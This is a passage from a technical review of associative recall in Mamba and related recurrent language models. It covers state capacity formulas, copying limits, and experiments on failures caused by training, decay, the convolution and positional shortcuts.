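An experimenter could test whether the shared signal causes the delay by training two versions of a small Mamba on associative recall, one with the usual arrangement and one with separate four-token filters for the content, the write vector, the read vector and the step size. Everything else would stay the same, and each version would need many random seeds. Replacing the content and the write vector at positions 4 and 5 would then show where each model stores the pair. If the shared signal causes the delay, the version with separate filters should usually write at position 4. If it still writes at position 5, the cause must be something else.

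Repeating the path patching on a Mamba-2 trained on text would be a useful version of this experiment, because Mamba-2's released code already filters the content, the write vector and the read vector in separate channels. The result would be harder to interpret, though, because Mamba-2's step size bypasses the convolution. With a late write, how strongly the layer stores C-3 would depend on its input at F, which contains information about C and 3 only if an earlier layer has passed it on. If Mamba-2 turned out to write at the value, either the separate filters or the different step size could be the reason.

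A different test, which would work on mamba-130m as it is, could check whether the layer benefits from seeing the next token. Wang and colleagues kept the token after the value the same in their original and altered sequences, so their results don't show whether it matters. One could change the F to another token, use the altered input at position 5 only to compute the step size, and measure how well the model still recalls the 3. If the next token helps determine which pairs the layer keeps, the strength of recall should vary with that token in a sensible way. On ordinary text, for example, the layer might store a pair more weakly when the next token shows that the value was only part of a word.

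Separate filters would also make it possible to remove the delay from a trained model that writes late. Shifting the filter weights for the content and the write vector one step towards the current token, while leaving those for the read vector unchanged, would make the layer write each pair at its value. The step size would need the same adjustment, and any weight already on the current token would be lost. If recall stayed the same, the delay would have no function in the trained model, though it might still have helped during training. The original Mamba doesn't allow this test because shifting its single filter would also remove the current token from the read vector, and the layer could no longer form the query.

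## How many pairs can the state hold?

In Gu and Dao's induction test, Mamba could still answer after about a million tokens because it had to remember only one pair and could ignore everything else. Copying a long string requires the state to hold much more, because the model must retain every token until it has repeated that token. The number of associations the model must hold at once therefore matters more than the length of the text.

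### Copying whole strings

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used a counting argument to prove a limit on copying for every model with a fixed-size state. Suppose a model reads a random string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $K$ letters and then has to repeat it. Once it has read the string, its output depends only on its state. A state of $m$ bits can take at most $2^m$ values, and each value leads to one output, so the model can reproduce at most $2^m$ of the $K^L$ possible strings:

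$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{2^m}{K^L}$$

If the state has fewer than $L\log_2 K - 1$ bits, the model fails on more than half of the strings. A Transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text.

Practical models are usually far from the limit. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a model may not be able to learn to use all that capacity, so they also ran experiments.

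In one experiment, researchers trained Mambas and Transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mambas. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy on longer strings fell to zero almost immediately, while the Transformers' accuracy fell more gradually. A copy counted as correct only if every letter was right, so a model that got 99% of letters right, with independent errors, would copy only about 5% of 300-letter strings. The sudden failure just past 50 letters can't mean that the state was full, since Mambas of about the same size could learn to copy much longer strings.

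A look-up task separates storage from matching more cleanly. In one version, the model reads a string, then a short sequence taken from it, and must give the tokens that followed that sequence in the string. In the other, the short sequence comes first, so the model knows what to look for and can ignore the rest of the string, as in Gu and Dao's test. Mambas trained on strings of up to 30 tokens did poorly on longer strings in the first version but answered perfectly in the second.

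Jelassi and colleagues also compared Mambas trained on text with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data, at sizes from about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mambas were generally slightly better at predicting text. But the smallest Pythia was much better than the largest Mamba at copying passages, and better at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. On a standard question-answering test, the largest models of each kind did about equally well with short paragraphs, but Mamba's score dropped faster as the paragraphs got longer.

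These results are from 2024 and concern the first generation of Mamba models. A newer test of separate pairs was more favourable to Mamba. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained small models of width 128 on sequences with 16 pairs and three queries, drawn from 256 keys and 256 values. The Transformer reached 100% accuracy after 12 passes through the training data, and Mamba reached 97.8% after 30. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at 0.5%, roughly chance. Mamba's 97.8% is weak support for the paper's conclusion that it struggles to retrieve by content. One result at 16 pairs also doesn't show how many more the model could have held.

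### How stored pairs interfere

According to Koren and colleagues' derivation, the linear layer whose circuit they worked out can store any number of pairs, but each one adds noise to every look-up.

In the earlier example, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, in a layer with $D = 64$ and $N = 16$, the query C matches the address of C with a strength of 1, so the 3 gets a score of about 1. C also slightly matches the addresses of A, F and D, because the token vectors overlap. If the addresses point in random directions, these unwanted matches average zero and have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or one quarter.

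The layer therefore returns a little of the 2, the 9 and the 1 along with the 3. Content vectors also overlap, typically by $1/\sqrt{D}$, or one eighth, so the small amount of 9 that the layer returns raises or lowers the score of an unrelated token such as 7. Each stored pair changes the score of 7 by about $1/4 \times 1/8 = 1/32$.

These changes have random signs and partly cancel. With 16 pairs, they add up to about $\sqrt{16}/32 = 1/8$. The correct content, 3, also overlaps with the 7, which adds another source of noise with a typical size of 1/8. Independent sources of noise combine through their variances, so the total variance is

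$$\sigma^2 = \frac{aN_f}{ND} + \frac{1}{D} = \frac{aN_f + N}{ND}$$

Here $N_f$ is the number of pairs, and $a$ is the number of noisy entries per pair. For a trained layer on associative recall with a single query, $a = 1$.

The 3 has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and the more tokens there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by chance. Among $V$ tokens with random scores, the highest typically reaches about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln V}$. The probability that the correct token still wins is

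$$p_{\text{recall}} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The first square root is the strength of the correct answer divided by the noise, and the second is the height of the strongest competitor in the same units.

For $V = 1{,}024$, the second term is 3.72. With 16 pairs, the first term is 5.66, and the difference of 1.93 gives a recall probability of 97%. The probability falls to 81% with 32 pairs and 44% with 64. At 64 pairs, the strongest competitor typically scores 1.04, slightly more than the correct answer.

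So recall gets worse gradually as the state holds more pairs, rather than failing once a fixed number of slots fill up, and a recall capacity means little without a stated accuracy. To hold twice as many pairs at the same accuracy, a layer needs roughly twice the product $ND$, as long as there are many more pairs than columns in the state. Vocabulary size matters much less, since increasing it from 1,024 to 50,000 tokens raises the second term only from 3.72 to 4.65.

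### What counts as a pair

The constant $a$ depends on what else the layer stores. With random vectors, $a$ is 2, because pairs that aren't facts, such as 2-C, add as much noise as the facts do. A trained layer avoids this noise by separating keys from values, which lowers $a$ to 1 and so doubles the number of pairs the layer can hold at a given accuracy.

In MQAR, the layer also stores accidental pairs from the random padding. In sequences with four tokens per fact, the average query comes after one accidental pair for every four facts, so $a$ is about 5/4. With random vectors and no separation, $a$ would be 3.

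Most of the memory saving comes from letting the addresses overlap. An earlier construction in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (2025) compresses the values but, according to Koren and colleagues, gives each key its own column of the state, so 512 keys would need 512 columns. Koren and colleagues report that a trained layer with $D = 64$ and only 32 columns solved MQAR perfectly with 512 keys.

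Because addresses overlap, a small state is practical only if we accept occasional errors. Guaranteeing a correct answer for every possible context requires a much larger one. In the worst case, all the noise has the same sign and nothing cancels, so the total grows with $N_f$ instead of its square root. Koren and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this case, but with 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, it requires $D$ and $N$ to be about 2,900 each if they are equal. That is more than the 1,024 dimensions that would give every token its own direction and remove the noise entirely.

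### How rough the formula is

The derivation assumes that the address and content vectors are random and that the noise is normally distributed. It also simplifies the competition between tokens in two ways that have opposite effects.

First, $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ overstates the highest random score. For 1,024 tokens it gives 3.72, while a more exact expression in the proof gives 3.12. Using 3.12 raises the predicted recall from 81% to 93% at 32 pairs and from 44% to 68% at 64.

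Second, the formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely, but the values of other pairs are more likely than the rest. If C accidentally matches the address of F, the score of 9 rises more than the score of an unrelated 7. With 16 columns, this adds noise of typical size one quarter to the score of 9. Koren and colleagues leave this out because most tokens in a large vocabulary aren't values in the context. When $N$ is small, the omission makes the formula too optimistic. A close fit may therefore be partly due to errors that cancel, so it's important to check the formula against trained models over a wide range of sizes.

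### Do trained models follow it?

Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models on grids of roughly 500 to 1,000 combinations of $D$ and $N$. The accuracy of linear models closely followed the predicted curve in both associative recall and MQAR. As predicted, a larger $D$ could make up for a smaller $N$, and vice versa. This is good evidence for the noise calculation, because the values of $a$ for these models, 1 and 5/4, come from counting pairs and not from fitting the results.

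For each combination, they trained three linear models or five full ones with different random seeds and reported only the best. In the full-model grid that they examined seed by seed, the boundary between success and failure was in about the same place for every seed, and the seeds differed mainly in isolated training failures. The formula therefore describes what a layer can achieve when training succeeds, and a single run may do much worse.

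The full Mamba layer, with its gate, nonlinearities and decay, fits the same curve if $a$ is about half as large, or 5/8 for MQAR. Nobody has derived this number, but the same value fits several combinations of vocabulary size and number of pairs, so it isn't just an adjustment to one plot. Halving $a$ doubles the number of pairs at any given accuracy. For a layer with $D = 64$, $N = 16$ and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives these recall probabilities:

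| Number of pairs | Linear layer, one query | Linear layer, MQAR | Full layer, MQAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| 32 | 81% | 71% | 95% |
| 64 | 44% | 32% | 71% |

The formula can also be checked against the ablation experiment, in which removing the gate, SiLU and decay didn't hurt accuracy. Those layers had the same $D$ and $N$, and the task used 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 128. The formula predicts 98.7% accuracy for the linear version, and the measured accuracy was 1.00. The ablation evidently didn't test the state's capacity much, so it couldn't have shown whether the removed parts increase it.

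Agarwal and colleagues measured 97.8%, and the formula suggests that something other than a lack of space may explain the missing 2%. Their other Mambas used a state with 16 columns. If the recall model did too, even one layer should have been able to recall more than 99.9% of the values.

### Larger vocabularies

Most of the grids used small vocabularies, but language models typically have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. Koren and colleagues therefore trained a linear layer with $D = 150$ and $N = 75$ on vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. The sequences were 1,000 to 4,000 tokens long, with one pair for every four tokens. For 250 pairs, the formula predicts that recall falls from 95% with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens to 77% with 50,000.

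Accuracy fell faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew. When the researchers converted accuracy back to the quantity inside $\Phi$, that quantity fell 1.18 to 1.56 times as steeply as predicted, depending on sequence length. They attribute the difference to approximations in the theory. The more exact expression for the highest random score can explain only a small part of it, since it would make the predicted decline about 1.08 times as steep over this range.

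The general pattern still holds, because a vocabulary 50 times larger reduces recall only moderately. But a formula fitted to a small vocabulary would probably overestimate recall with the vocabulary of a real language model.

### Adding layers

Each layer of a model has its own state. Koren and colleagues show that, for recall, $\Lambda$ simplified layers can work like a single layer whose state has $\Lambda N$ columns, so the same formula applies with $\Lambda N$ in place of $N$.

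Every layer can store all the pairs under its own addresses, rather than only a share of them, because each block adds its result to the running representation and leaves the original tokens available to later layers. At the query C, each layer returns the 3 with some noise from accidental matches. These matches differ between layers, so C might resemble F in one layer and D in another. Adding up the results therefore strengthens the 3 more than the noise.

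Adding layers can't average away all of the noise. The content vectors of 3 and 7 overlap by the same amount in every layer because every layer uses the same token vectors. Only a larger $D$ reduces this overlap.

In the experiments, accuracy depended on the product of depth and state size. One layer with 12 columns, two layers with 6, three with 4 and four with 3 all scored about 0.38 on one MQAR task. Depth gave no separate advantage on this task, but it helped when a key's value changed.

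Applying this multiplication to a model trained on text is risky because it assumes that every layer stores the same pairs and contributes to the answer. Wang and colleagues found that one of the 24 layers in mamba-130m accounted for most of the model's induction. Multiplying that layer's state size by 24 would presumably overestimate the model's recall capacity by a wide margin.

### Which arrangement of heads helps

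Mamba-2 divides its channels into $M$ heads, and the heads can share some of their vectors. Dao and Gu compared four arrangements, named after their counterparts in attention. Koren and colleagues worked out which single-head layer each would match on recall:

| Arrangement | What the heads share | Matching single-head layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-value | Write and read vectors | $D$ and $N$ unchanged |
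| Multi-query | Content and write vector | $D/M$ in place of $D$ |
| Multi-key | Content and read vector | $D/M$ in place of $D$ |
| Multi-head | Nothing | Up to $MN$ in place of $N$ |

Mamba-2 uses the multi-value arrangement. Each head stores a different part of the content under the same address, so together the heads work like one large head.

The multi-query and multi-key arrangements are worse because they compress the content into $D/M$ channels before storing it. Their additional read or write vectors don't make up for the loss. With a single shared write vector, for example, every head's read vector has to match the same address, so the heads can't use different codes for a key.

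In the multi-head arrangement, each head has its own addresses, so an accidental match between C and F in one head is unlikely to occur in the others. The state contains no more numbers than in the multi-value arrangement, so the benefit comes from using the same memory better. The increase to $MN$ is an upper limit, and the real increase is probably smaller, because the proof gives every head the whole content vector, whereas a head in the simplified Mamba-2 layer gets only its own share.

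Experiments on MQAR with a fixed $D$ agreed with the predicted order. Multi-head layers did best, multi-value heads matched a single head, and multi-query and multi-key heads did worse. Dao and Gu also found higher perplexity on text with multi-query and multi-key heads than with multi-value heads. Multi-head layers need more parameters, however, and Koren and colleagues note that multi-value is the stronger design for the same number of parameters.

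### The minimum that any fixed state needs

Another kind of recurrent layer might store pairs more efficiently. Koren and colleagues set a limit on how efficiently it could do so, using an argument similar to the one about copying strings.

Suppose a context contains $N_f$ pairs, with values chosen at random from half the vocabulary. Each value carries $\log_2(V/2)$ bits of information. After the last pair, we save the model's state and run the model from it once for every key in the context. If the model answers correctly, we get all the values back, so the state must have contained the information in all of them. For a state of $S$ numbers with $b$ bits each, and an error rate of $\delta$, this gives

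$$bS \ge (1-\delta)\,N_f\log_2\frac{V}{2} - 1$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the model updates its state, so it applies to the full Mamba as well as the linear layer.

The required memory and the product $ND$ in the recall formula both grow in proportion to $N_f \log V$, so no fixed-state model can improve on the linear layer's growth rate. If the number of pairs doubles, the memory needed for reliable recall must eventually double too, whatever the update rule.

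But the limit leaves much room for improvement at any given size. The layer in the worked example has 2,048 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 32 bits each. With a vocabulary of 1,024, there are 512 keys, and each value carries 9 bits. The values for all 512 keys would therefore take 4,608 bits, only 7% of what the state could hold. Yet the formula predicts that the linear layer will get more than half of its answers wrong with just 64 pairs. Another update rule could in principle store many more pairs in the same state, and the lower bound doesn't rule out that Mamba itself uses the state better.

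### Recall in models trained on text

To see whether the same trend appears in language models, Koren and colleagues tested four Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, without training them on the task. Each prompt listed random eight-letter keys with five-digit values, such as "bxwgemhg=64304", and ended with one of the keys. The model had to continue with the matching value. They used 30 random contexts for each number of pairs, with 32 queries per context.

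In all four models, accuracy fell as the number of pairs increased. The largest model, which also has the largest state, was the most accurate, but accuracy didn't consistently increase with size among the other three.

This agrees with the theory only in a general way, because almost any explanation of limited memory would predict that accuracy falls as pairs are added. The inconsistent ranking suggests that state size wasn't the only factor. The task also differs from MQAR, because a random string of eight letters usually takes several tokens. The model has to combine these into one key before looking up the value, which may also take several tokens to produce. Some of the errors could come from those steps.

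### Where the formula may fail

The formula assumes that any two keys overlap only by chance, but in a model trained on text, related words may have similar keys. Suppose the layer from the worked example has stored 16 pairs, and one incorrect key overlaps with the query by 0.5. That key's value then starts with a score of 0.5 instead of about 0. By the same noise calculation, it would score higher than the correct value about 2% of the time, or about 5% with 32 pairs. Several similar keys in one context could therefore cause more errors than expected from the number of pairs alone.

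In ordinary text, a layer can't filter out accidental pairs as easily as in MQAR. Even with that filter, 1,000 random padding tokens would add about 250 accidental pairs. But text is partly predictable, so a model doesn't have to store a word it could guess from the surrounding sentence, and many tokens in the vocabulary aren't plausible competitors.

Copying experiments by Jelassi and colleagues suggest that this predictability matters. When they shuffled the words of the passages, both kinds of model copied less accurately, but the Mambas' accuracy fell more. Even the largest Mamba then failed to copy any string of 300 tokens. Accidental pairs and predictable words have opposite effects, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger. Koren and colleagues say it still has to be shown that their formula applies to language modelling.

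The linear layer has no decay, so the first pair is as strong as the last. In a full Mamba, an old pair can fade while newer ones stay strong. If one of the 16 pairs in the worked example faded to half its strength and the others didn't, the probability of recalling it would drop from 97% to 44%, the same as with 64 pairs of equal strength. Because recall in a full Mamba can depend on a pair's age, a single number can't describe its capacity.

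**Numerical precision.** The lower bound depends on the number of bits per entry, but the recall formula doesn't. Ignoring precision seems reasonable for a single write, because rounding a number to eight significant bits changes it by less than half a percent, while the noise from overlapping pairs is already 18% of the correct score at 16 pairs. Over a long context, though, a layer that stored its state at low precision would round it after every token, and a small write could disappear when the layer added it to a much larger number.

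## Which recall failures have a cause other than capacity?

If a state is too small, recall should get worse gradually as the context contains more pairs, as in the capacity formula of Koren and colleagues. Many of the failures reported for Mamba and similar models don't fit this pattern. Some happen with only four pairs, and some disappear when the same architecture gets different training. Each possible cause should leave its own pattern:

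| Cause | Recall should get worse when | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | The context has more pairs | A larger state |
| Decay | The pair is further back | Slower decay |
| Gaps in training | The test differs from the training data, or the model never learned the task | Different training for the same architecture |
| The convolution | The order or spacing of tokens changes | A route around the convolution |

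Several causes can lower accuracy on the same input, so finding which change fixes a failure is usually more informative than finding where it occurs.

### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee, who compared layers with and without a convolution in a factorial experiment, also tested recurrent models on a task that requires very little storage. Each sequence starts with four key-value pairs, such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1. A long run of irrelevant tokens follows, then one of the four keys and a blank where the model must give that key's value.

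One experiment compared attention with three recurrent models: the experimenters' own version of Mamba-2, a gated DeltaNet with a convolution, and a layer based on RWKV-7. Every model had two layers, because the answer comes after the query in this task and even attention fails with one layer. On sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, the recurrent models scored 0.017 to 0.019 on average, while guessing among the 54 possible values would score 0.019. None of their 45 training runs scored above 0.023, whereas attention scored 1.000 in all 15 of its runs.

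A lack of capacity can't easily explain this. With a single layer, the same version of Mamba-2 had recalled eight pairs perfectly, and the gated DeltaNet had recalled 32 almost perfectly. The shortest sequences, at 64 tokens, have room for only 32 separate pairs, including any that the distractors might form, so the gated DeltaNet should have done well on them even if it had stored everything. This argument doesn't apply to that version of Mamba-2, which did much worse with 32 pairs.

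### Changing only the training

Boesch and Wee suggest that the models fail to learn what to ignore. A model has to store the four pairs and keep the distractors out of its state, but the only feedback in training is on one token at the end of each sequence. If an untrained model writes everything to its state, the distractors interfere with the pairs before the query arrives. The error at the end then carries very little information about which writes the model should have left out.

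An experiment tested this by changing the training but not the architecture. During training, the distance between the pairs and the query varied at random from zero to the maximum, while evaluation always used the maximum. A model that had scored 0.021 now scored 1.000. Shorter distances leave room for fewer distractors, so the model can presumably learn to recall first and to ignore distractors afterwards.

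This repair was demonstrated on the gated DeltaNet with a convolution, not on Mamba-2. The model also read each sequence in both directions, which Mamba doesn't do. A version that read only forwards succeeded with five of ten random seeds, so reading backwards isn't essential. It is unknown whether the same training would work for Mamba-2.

Success depended heavily on the seed. The next table shows how many runs of the two-directional model scored above 0.8 on sequences of 64 tokens.

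| Queries scored per sequence | Distance in training | Successful seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always the maximum | 0 of 5 |
| Four | Always the maximum | 1 of 10 |
| One | Varied | 7 of 10 |
| Four | Varied | 6 of 10 |

Boesch and Wee emphasise the increase from one success in ten to seven in ten (p = 0.02), but those conditions differ in both distance and number of queries. With four queries in both conditions, varying the distance raised successes from one in ten to six in ten (p = 0.06). The direction is the same in every comparison, so distance probably matters, but ten seeds are too few to measure its effect precisely.

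The table also shows that scoring four queries instead of one hardly helped, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the write rule just needed more feedback. Boesch and Wee conclude that recall depends on whether training covers a range of distances. They didn't examine the state, so it isn't clear whether the failed models store the pairs and then lose them, or never learn to store them. Giving those models the query immediately after the four pairs would help settle this.

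In a harder version of the task, the distractors reuse the four keys with new values, and the correct answer is each key's first value. With 256 tokens, training with random distances failed in all nine runs, but increasing the distance gradually worked in four out of five. With 512 tokens, a gradual increase on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but all six succeeded when the distance grew only while the model's accuracy stayed above 0.6. A shortage of memory wouldn't depend on the training schedule in this way. The convolution still mattered, since the gated DeltaNet without one failed in all ten runs with 64 tokens under either kind of training.

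Boesch and Wee say that a companion paper found a similar effect in much larger recurrent models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, converted from Transformers. But those models' accuracy dropped to chance when the test used tokens that hadn't appeared in the retrieval training. They had learned to recall particular symbols instead of learning a rule that works for any token.

### Is decay a better explanation?

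Recurrent models could also fail because their states fade. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, make this case for Mamba and many related models. (This is Peihao Wang's group, not the group that traced induction through mamba-130m.) They measure the influence of an earlier token by how much a small change to it would alter a later output, and prove that this influence falls at least exponentially with distance:

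$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\big(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\big), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\big(\log(1/A_{\max})\big)$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest retention factor in the layer, which must be below 1. In Mamba models of several sizes, the influence fell roughly exponentially with distance, before and during training.

They also hid a false statement at different places in a long document and asked two language models to retrieve it. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning, as we would expect from decay.

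Exponential decay can be slow enough not to matter. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.9999, about 90% of a token's contribution remains after 1,000 tokens. Gu and Dao's induction test and the slow-fading heads in *Stuffed Mamba* show that trained models can retain content for even longer. So we can't tell from the theorem alone whether a model will have forgotten something at a given distance.

Forgetting over distance also doesn't explain the distractor experiment well. The models were already at chance with 64 tokens, and the gated DeltaNet succeeded after a change in training even though it still had a decay factor. Boesch and Wee also point out that accuracy didn't fall further in longer sequences, but this is weak evidence because accuracy was already at chance.

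Decay might instead interfere with learning, as Okpekpe and Orvieto suggested. Short distances would then give the model a stronger signal to remember, which would explain why varying the distance helps. Repeating the distractor task with the basic DeltaNet, which has no decay, would test this. If DeltaNet failed as often as the other models under the original training, decay would be an unlikely cause.

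Long texts can also cause failures that don't come from a lack of space. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute some failures on texts longer than those in training to "unexplored states". The model reaches states unlike any it reached in training, so it hasn't learned how to use them.

### Learning where the pairs usually are

A model can also do very well at recall in training and fail when the same number of pairs appears somewhere else. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, trained Mambas with about 130 million parameters on three versions of MQAR. The pairs came at the beginning, at the end, or scattered throughout the sequence. They then tested each model on all three versions:

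| Position of pairs in the test | Trained with pairs at the beginning | Trained with pairs at the end | Trained with scattered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 99.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| End | 15.4% | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| Scattered | 22.4% | 54.1% | 81.0% |

The model trained with pairs at the beginning had evidently learned to rely on their position. This works when only queries and padding follow the pairs, but it fails when the pairs move. Pythia, a Transformer of similar size, kept an accuracy of about 94% in both tests where Mamba fell to 15% and 22%.

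You et al. also gave one key several different values at different places in the sequence. Models trained with pairs at the beginning mostly returned a value from the first quarter of the sequence, while those trained with pairs at the end mostly returned one from the last quarter.

The length of keys and values caused similar problems. A Mamba trained on single-token values scored zero on two-token values, whereas one trained on two-token values was nearly perfect on both lengths. To produce a value's second token, a model has to treat the first token as a key, as an induction head would. The result supports the earlier suspicion that training on associative recall teaches Mamba a narrower skill than induction.

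In another test, every key had two tokens and the second token was always the same. Mamba's accuracy stayed above 90% with four pairs but fell sharply with more. In ordinary training data, the last token of a key is often enough to identify the pair, so the model may have learned to rely mostly on that token. Keys that all end in the same token would then be hard to tell apart.

Enlarging the state helped with some of these failures but not others. When You and colleagues trained and tested on scattered pairs, a state four times as large raised accuracy from 81% to 97%, so the original model was probably short of space. When they trained with pairs at the beginning and tested with them at the end, doubling the state raised accuracy from 15% to 40%, but quadrupling it gave only 36%. In the test where all keys ended in the same token, doubling the state raised the score from 66% to 79%, but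 quadrupling it lowered the score to 57%. Capacity alone can't explain why quadrupling the state gave worse results than doubling it in these last two tests.

You and colleagues blame the step size, because it depends directly on only the four tokens in the short convolution's window. Their remedy multiplies the step size by a signal from a second, much longer convolution:

$$\Delta_t = W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{Conv}_{\text{short}}(X_t)\big)\odot \sigma\big(\mathrm{Conv}_{\text{long}}(X_t)\big)$$

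where $\sigma$ is SiLU. This adds about 4 million parameters. On scattered pairs with four-token keys and eight-token values, where the original Mamba and both versions with larger states had scored below 5%, accuracy rose to 80.5%. The extra information clearly makes a difference there.

The repair did much less to reduce the reliance on position. Trained on pairs at the beginning, the repaired model scored 42% when the pairs were at the end and 36% when they were scattered, only slightly more than a Mamba with twice the state. The narrow view of the step size is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for this shortcut. Training on scattered pairs raised the same two scores to 78% and 81% without changing the architecture.

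You et al. also report that Hyena and RWKV don't show the positional shortcut. But both models scored below 5% on all the positional tests reported, including the one where the training and test data had the same format. Neither had learned to recall pairs, so these tests can't determine whether they would have relied on the pairs' position.

### When the order of tokens is reversed

The convolution gives each position in its window a different weight, so 1 2 3 and 3 2 1 produce different mixtures even though they contain the same tokens. Recall depends on this sensitivity to order. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues studied its drawbacks in small models whose equations match those of Mamba-2.

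In one task, the model reads a number followed by two symbols, each of which stands for an amount to add or subtract. For example, the symbol 3 means "subtract 2" and 4 means "subtract 8". Most pairs of symbols mean the sum of their two amounts, but the experimenters defined 3 4 as "subtract 6" instead of "subtract 10", and left 4 3 out of the training data. When given 4 3, a model that adds the amounts will subtract 10, while one that treats 4 3 as equivalent to 3 4 will subtract 6.

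When Mamba learned a general rule at all, it nearly always subtracted 10. Transformers can learn either rule, depending on the size of their starting weights. The training data are consistent with both answers, so subtracting 10 isn't a mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore built a version in which the order of the symbols never matters and the amounts don't add up in any consistent way. Mamba models with two to six layers learned 3 4 perfectly but failed on 4 3.

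The original task's sequences have only eight tokens, and two stacked convolutions are enough to reach back six. Two interventions on this task show that the convolution carries the information. Blocking the state's route from the number and the two symbols to later tokens left the answers almost unchanged. When the experimenters replaced the convolution's output at the later tokens with its output from a 4 3 sequence, the model gave the answer for 4 3 on nearly every combination. Setting all the convolution's weights to 1, so that order no longer affected the mixture, made a five-layer model favour the symmetric answer. Adding explicit position information had a similar effect on a two-layer model that had previously learned neither rule.

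The other task is closer to recall. The model is given five orderings of the same three numbers, for instance 28 92 37 and 92 28 37. After some filler, it is given one of them in reverse, such as 37 92 28, and must identify which of the five was reversed. The filler is long enough that the convolutions can't reach from the reversed sequence back to the original five, so the model has to use its state.

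Mamba reached 100% on the training data but did no better than guessing on new combinations of numbers. A Transformer solved the task, as did a Mamba with position information and an extra connection that bypassed the convolution and fed the tokens directly to the state update. With two layers, this modified Mamba did better than the Transformer. The state can evidently hold and compare the five short sequences, so capacity isn't the obstacle.

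This repair made two changes at once, and Chen and colleagues say that the position information also played a significant role. The result shows that the state update can match reversed sequences when it gets suitable input, but not how much of the improvement came from bypassing the convolution. It's also unclear how much this weakness matters in practice, because ordinary copying keeps tokens in their original order and all of these models were small and trained on artificial data.

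### A few weak heads in large models

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for the source of retrieval failures in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, with two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba layer. Llamba-8B uses Mamba-2 layers and was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B.

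Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter from A to D, so it needs to find the letter that belongs to the right option as well as know the answer. Bick and colleagues found that two kinds of head do this together:

- A gather head collects the tokens of each option, including its letter, at the option's last token, usually a line break.
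- An aggregate head in a later layer reads these summaries from the end of the prompt and gives the most weight to the correct one.

They found these heads by removing layers from the end of each model until its MMLU score suddenly dropped. They kept the last version before the drop and switched off all heads in its last two layers except the ones that seemed to matter. In the original Mamba, each channel counts as a head. The next table gives the MMLU accuracy of these reduced models. Guessing would score 25%.

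| Heads kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Scores on general-knowledge tests stayed within about two points in each model, so the heads find the answer's letter but don't supply the knowledge. The recurrent models needed more heads or channels than Llama did. Llama kept one head of each kind, Llamba kept one gather head and two aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba kept four channels of each kind.

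Bick and colleagues also restricted the gather heads to reading within an option and the aggregate heads to reading the summaries. MMLU accuracy stayed the same in all three models. This is good evidence that the recurrent models can answer in the same two steps as the Transformer, because the restriction rules out most other routes through those layers.

Arora and colleagues had earlier found different mechanisms in small Mambas and Transformers. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to shallow models and synthetic tasks. The tasks also have different requirements, since an answer option, unlike a key and its value, may be much longer than the convolution's window.

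The recurrent models use the same two steps but carry them out less precisely. In maps of their implicit attention, gather heads often read beyond the edge of an option, and aggregate heads spread weight over the tokens around each summary. Llama's maps have much sharper peaks. Bick and colleagues judged this difference by eye rather than measuring it, and the maps alone can't show that the imprecision causes wrong answers.

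Replacing individual heads gives more direct evidence. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama, then put the layers together. The combined model scored 64% on the knowledge tests (Llama scored 69%) but only 33% on MMLU (Llama scored 67%). When they put Llama's own layers back one at a time, most swaps made little difference to the MMLU score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring one attention head in that layer raised it to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%.

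Two heads account for about half of the gap in this model. That supports the claim that the deficit is concentrated in a few places, though the other half is unexplained. The layers had never been trained together, so the deficit might be in different places in a recurrent model trained as a whole.

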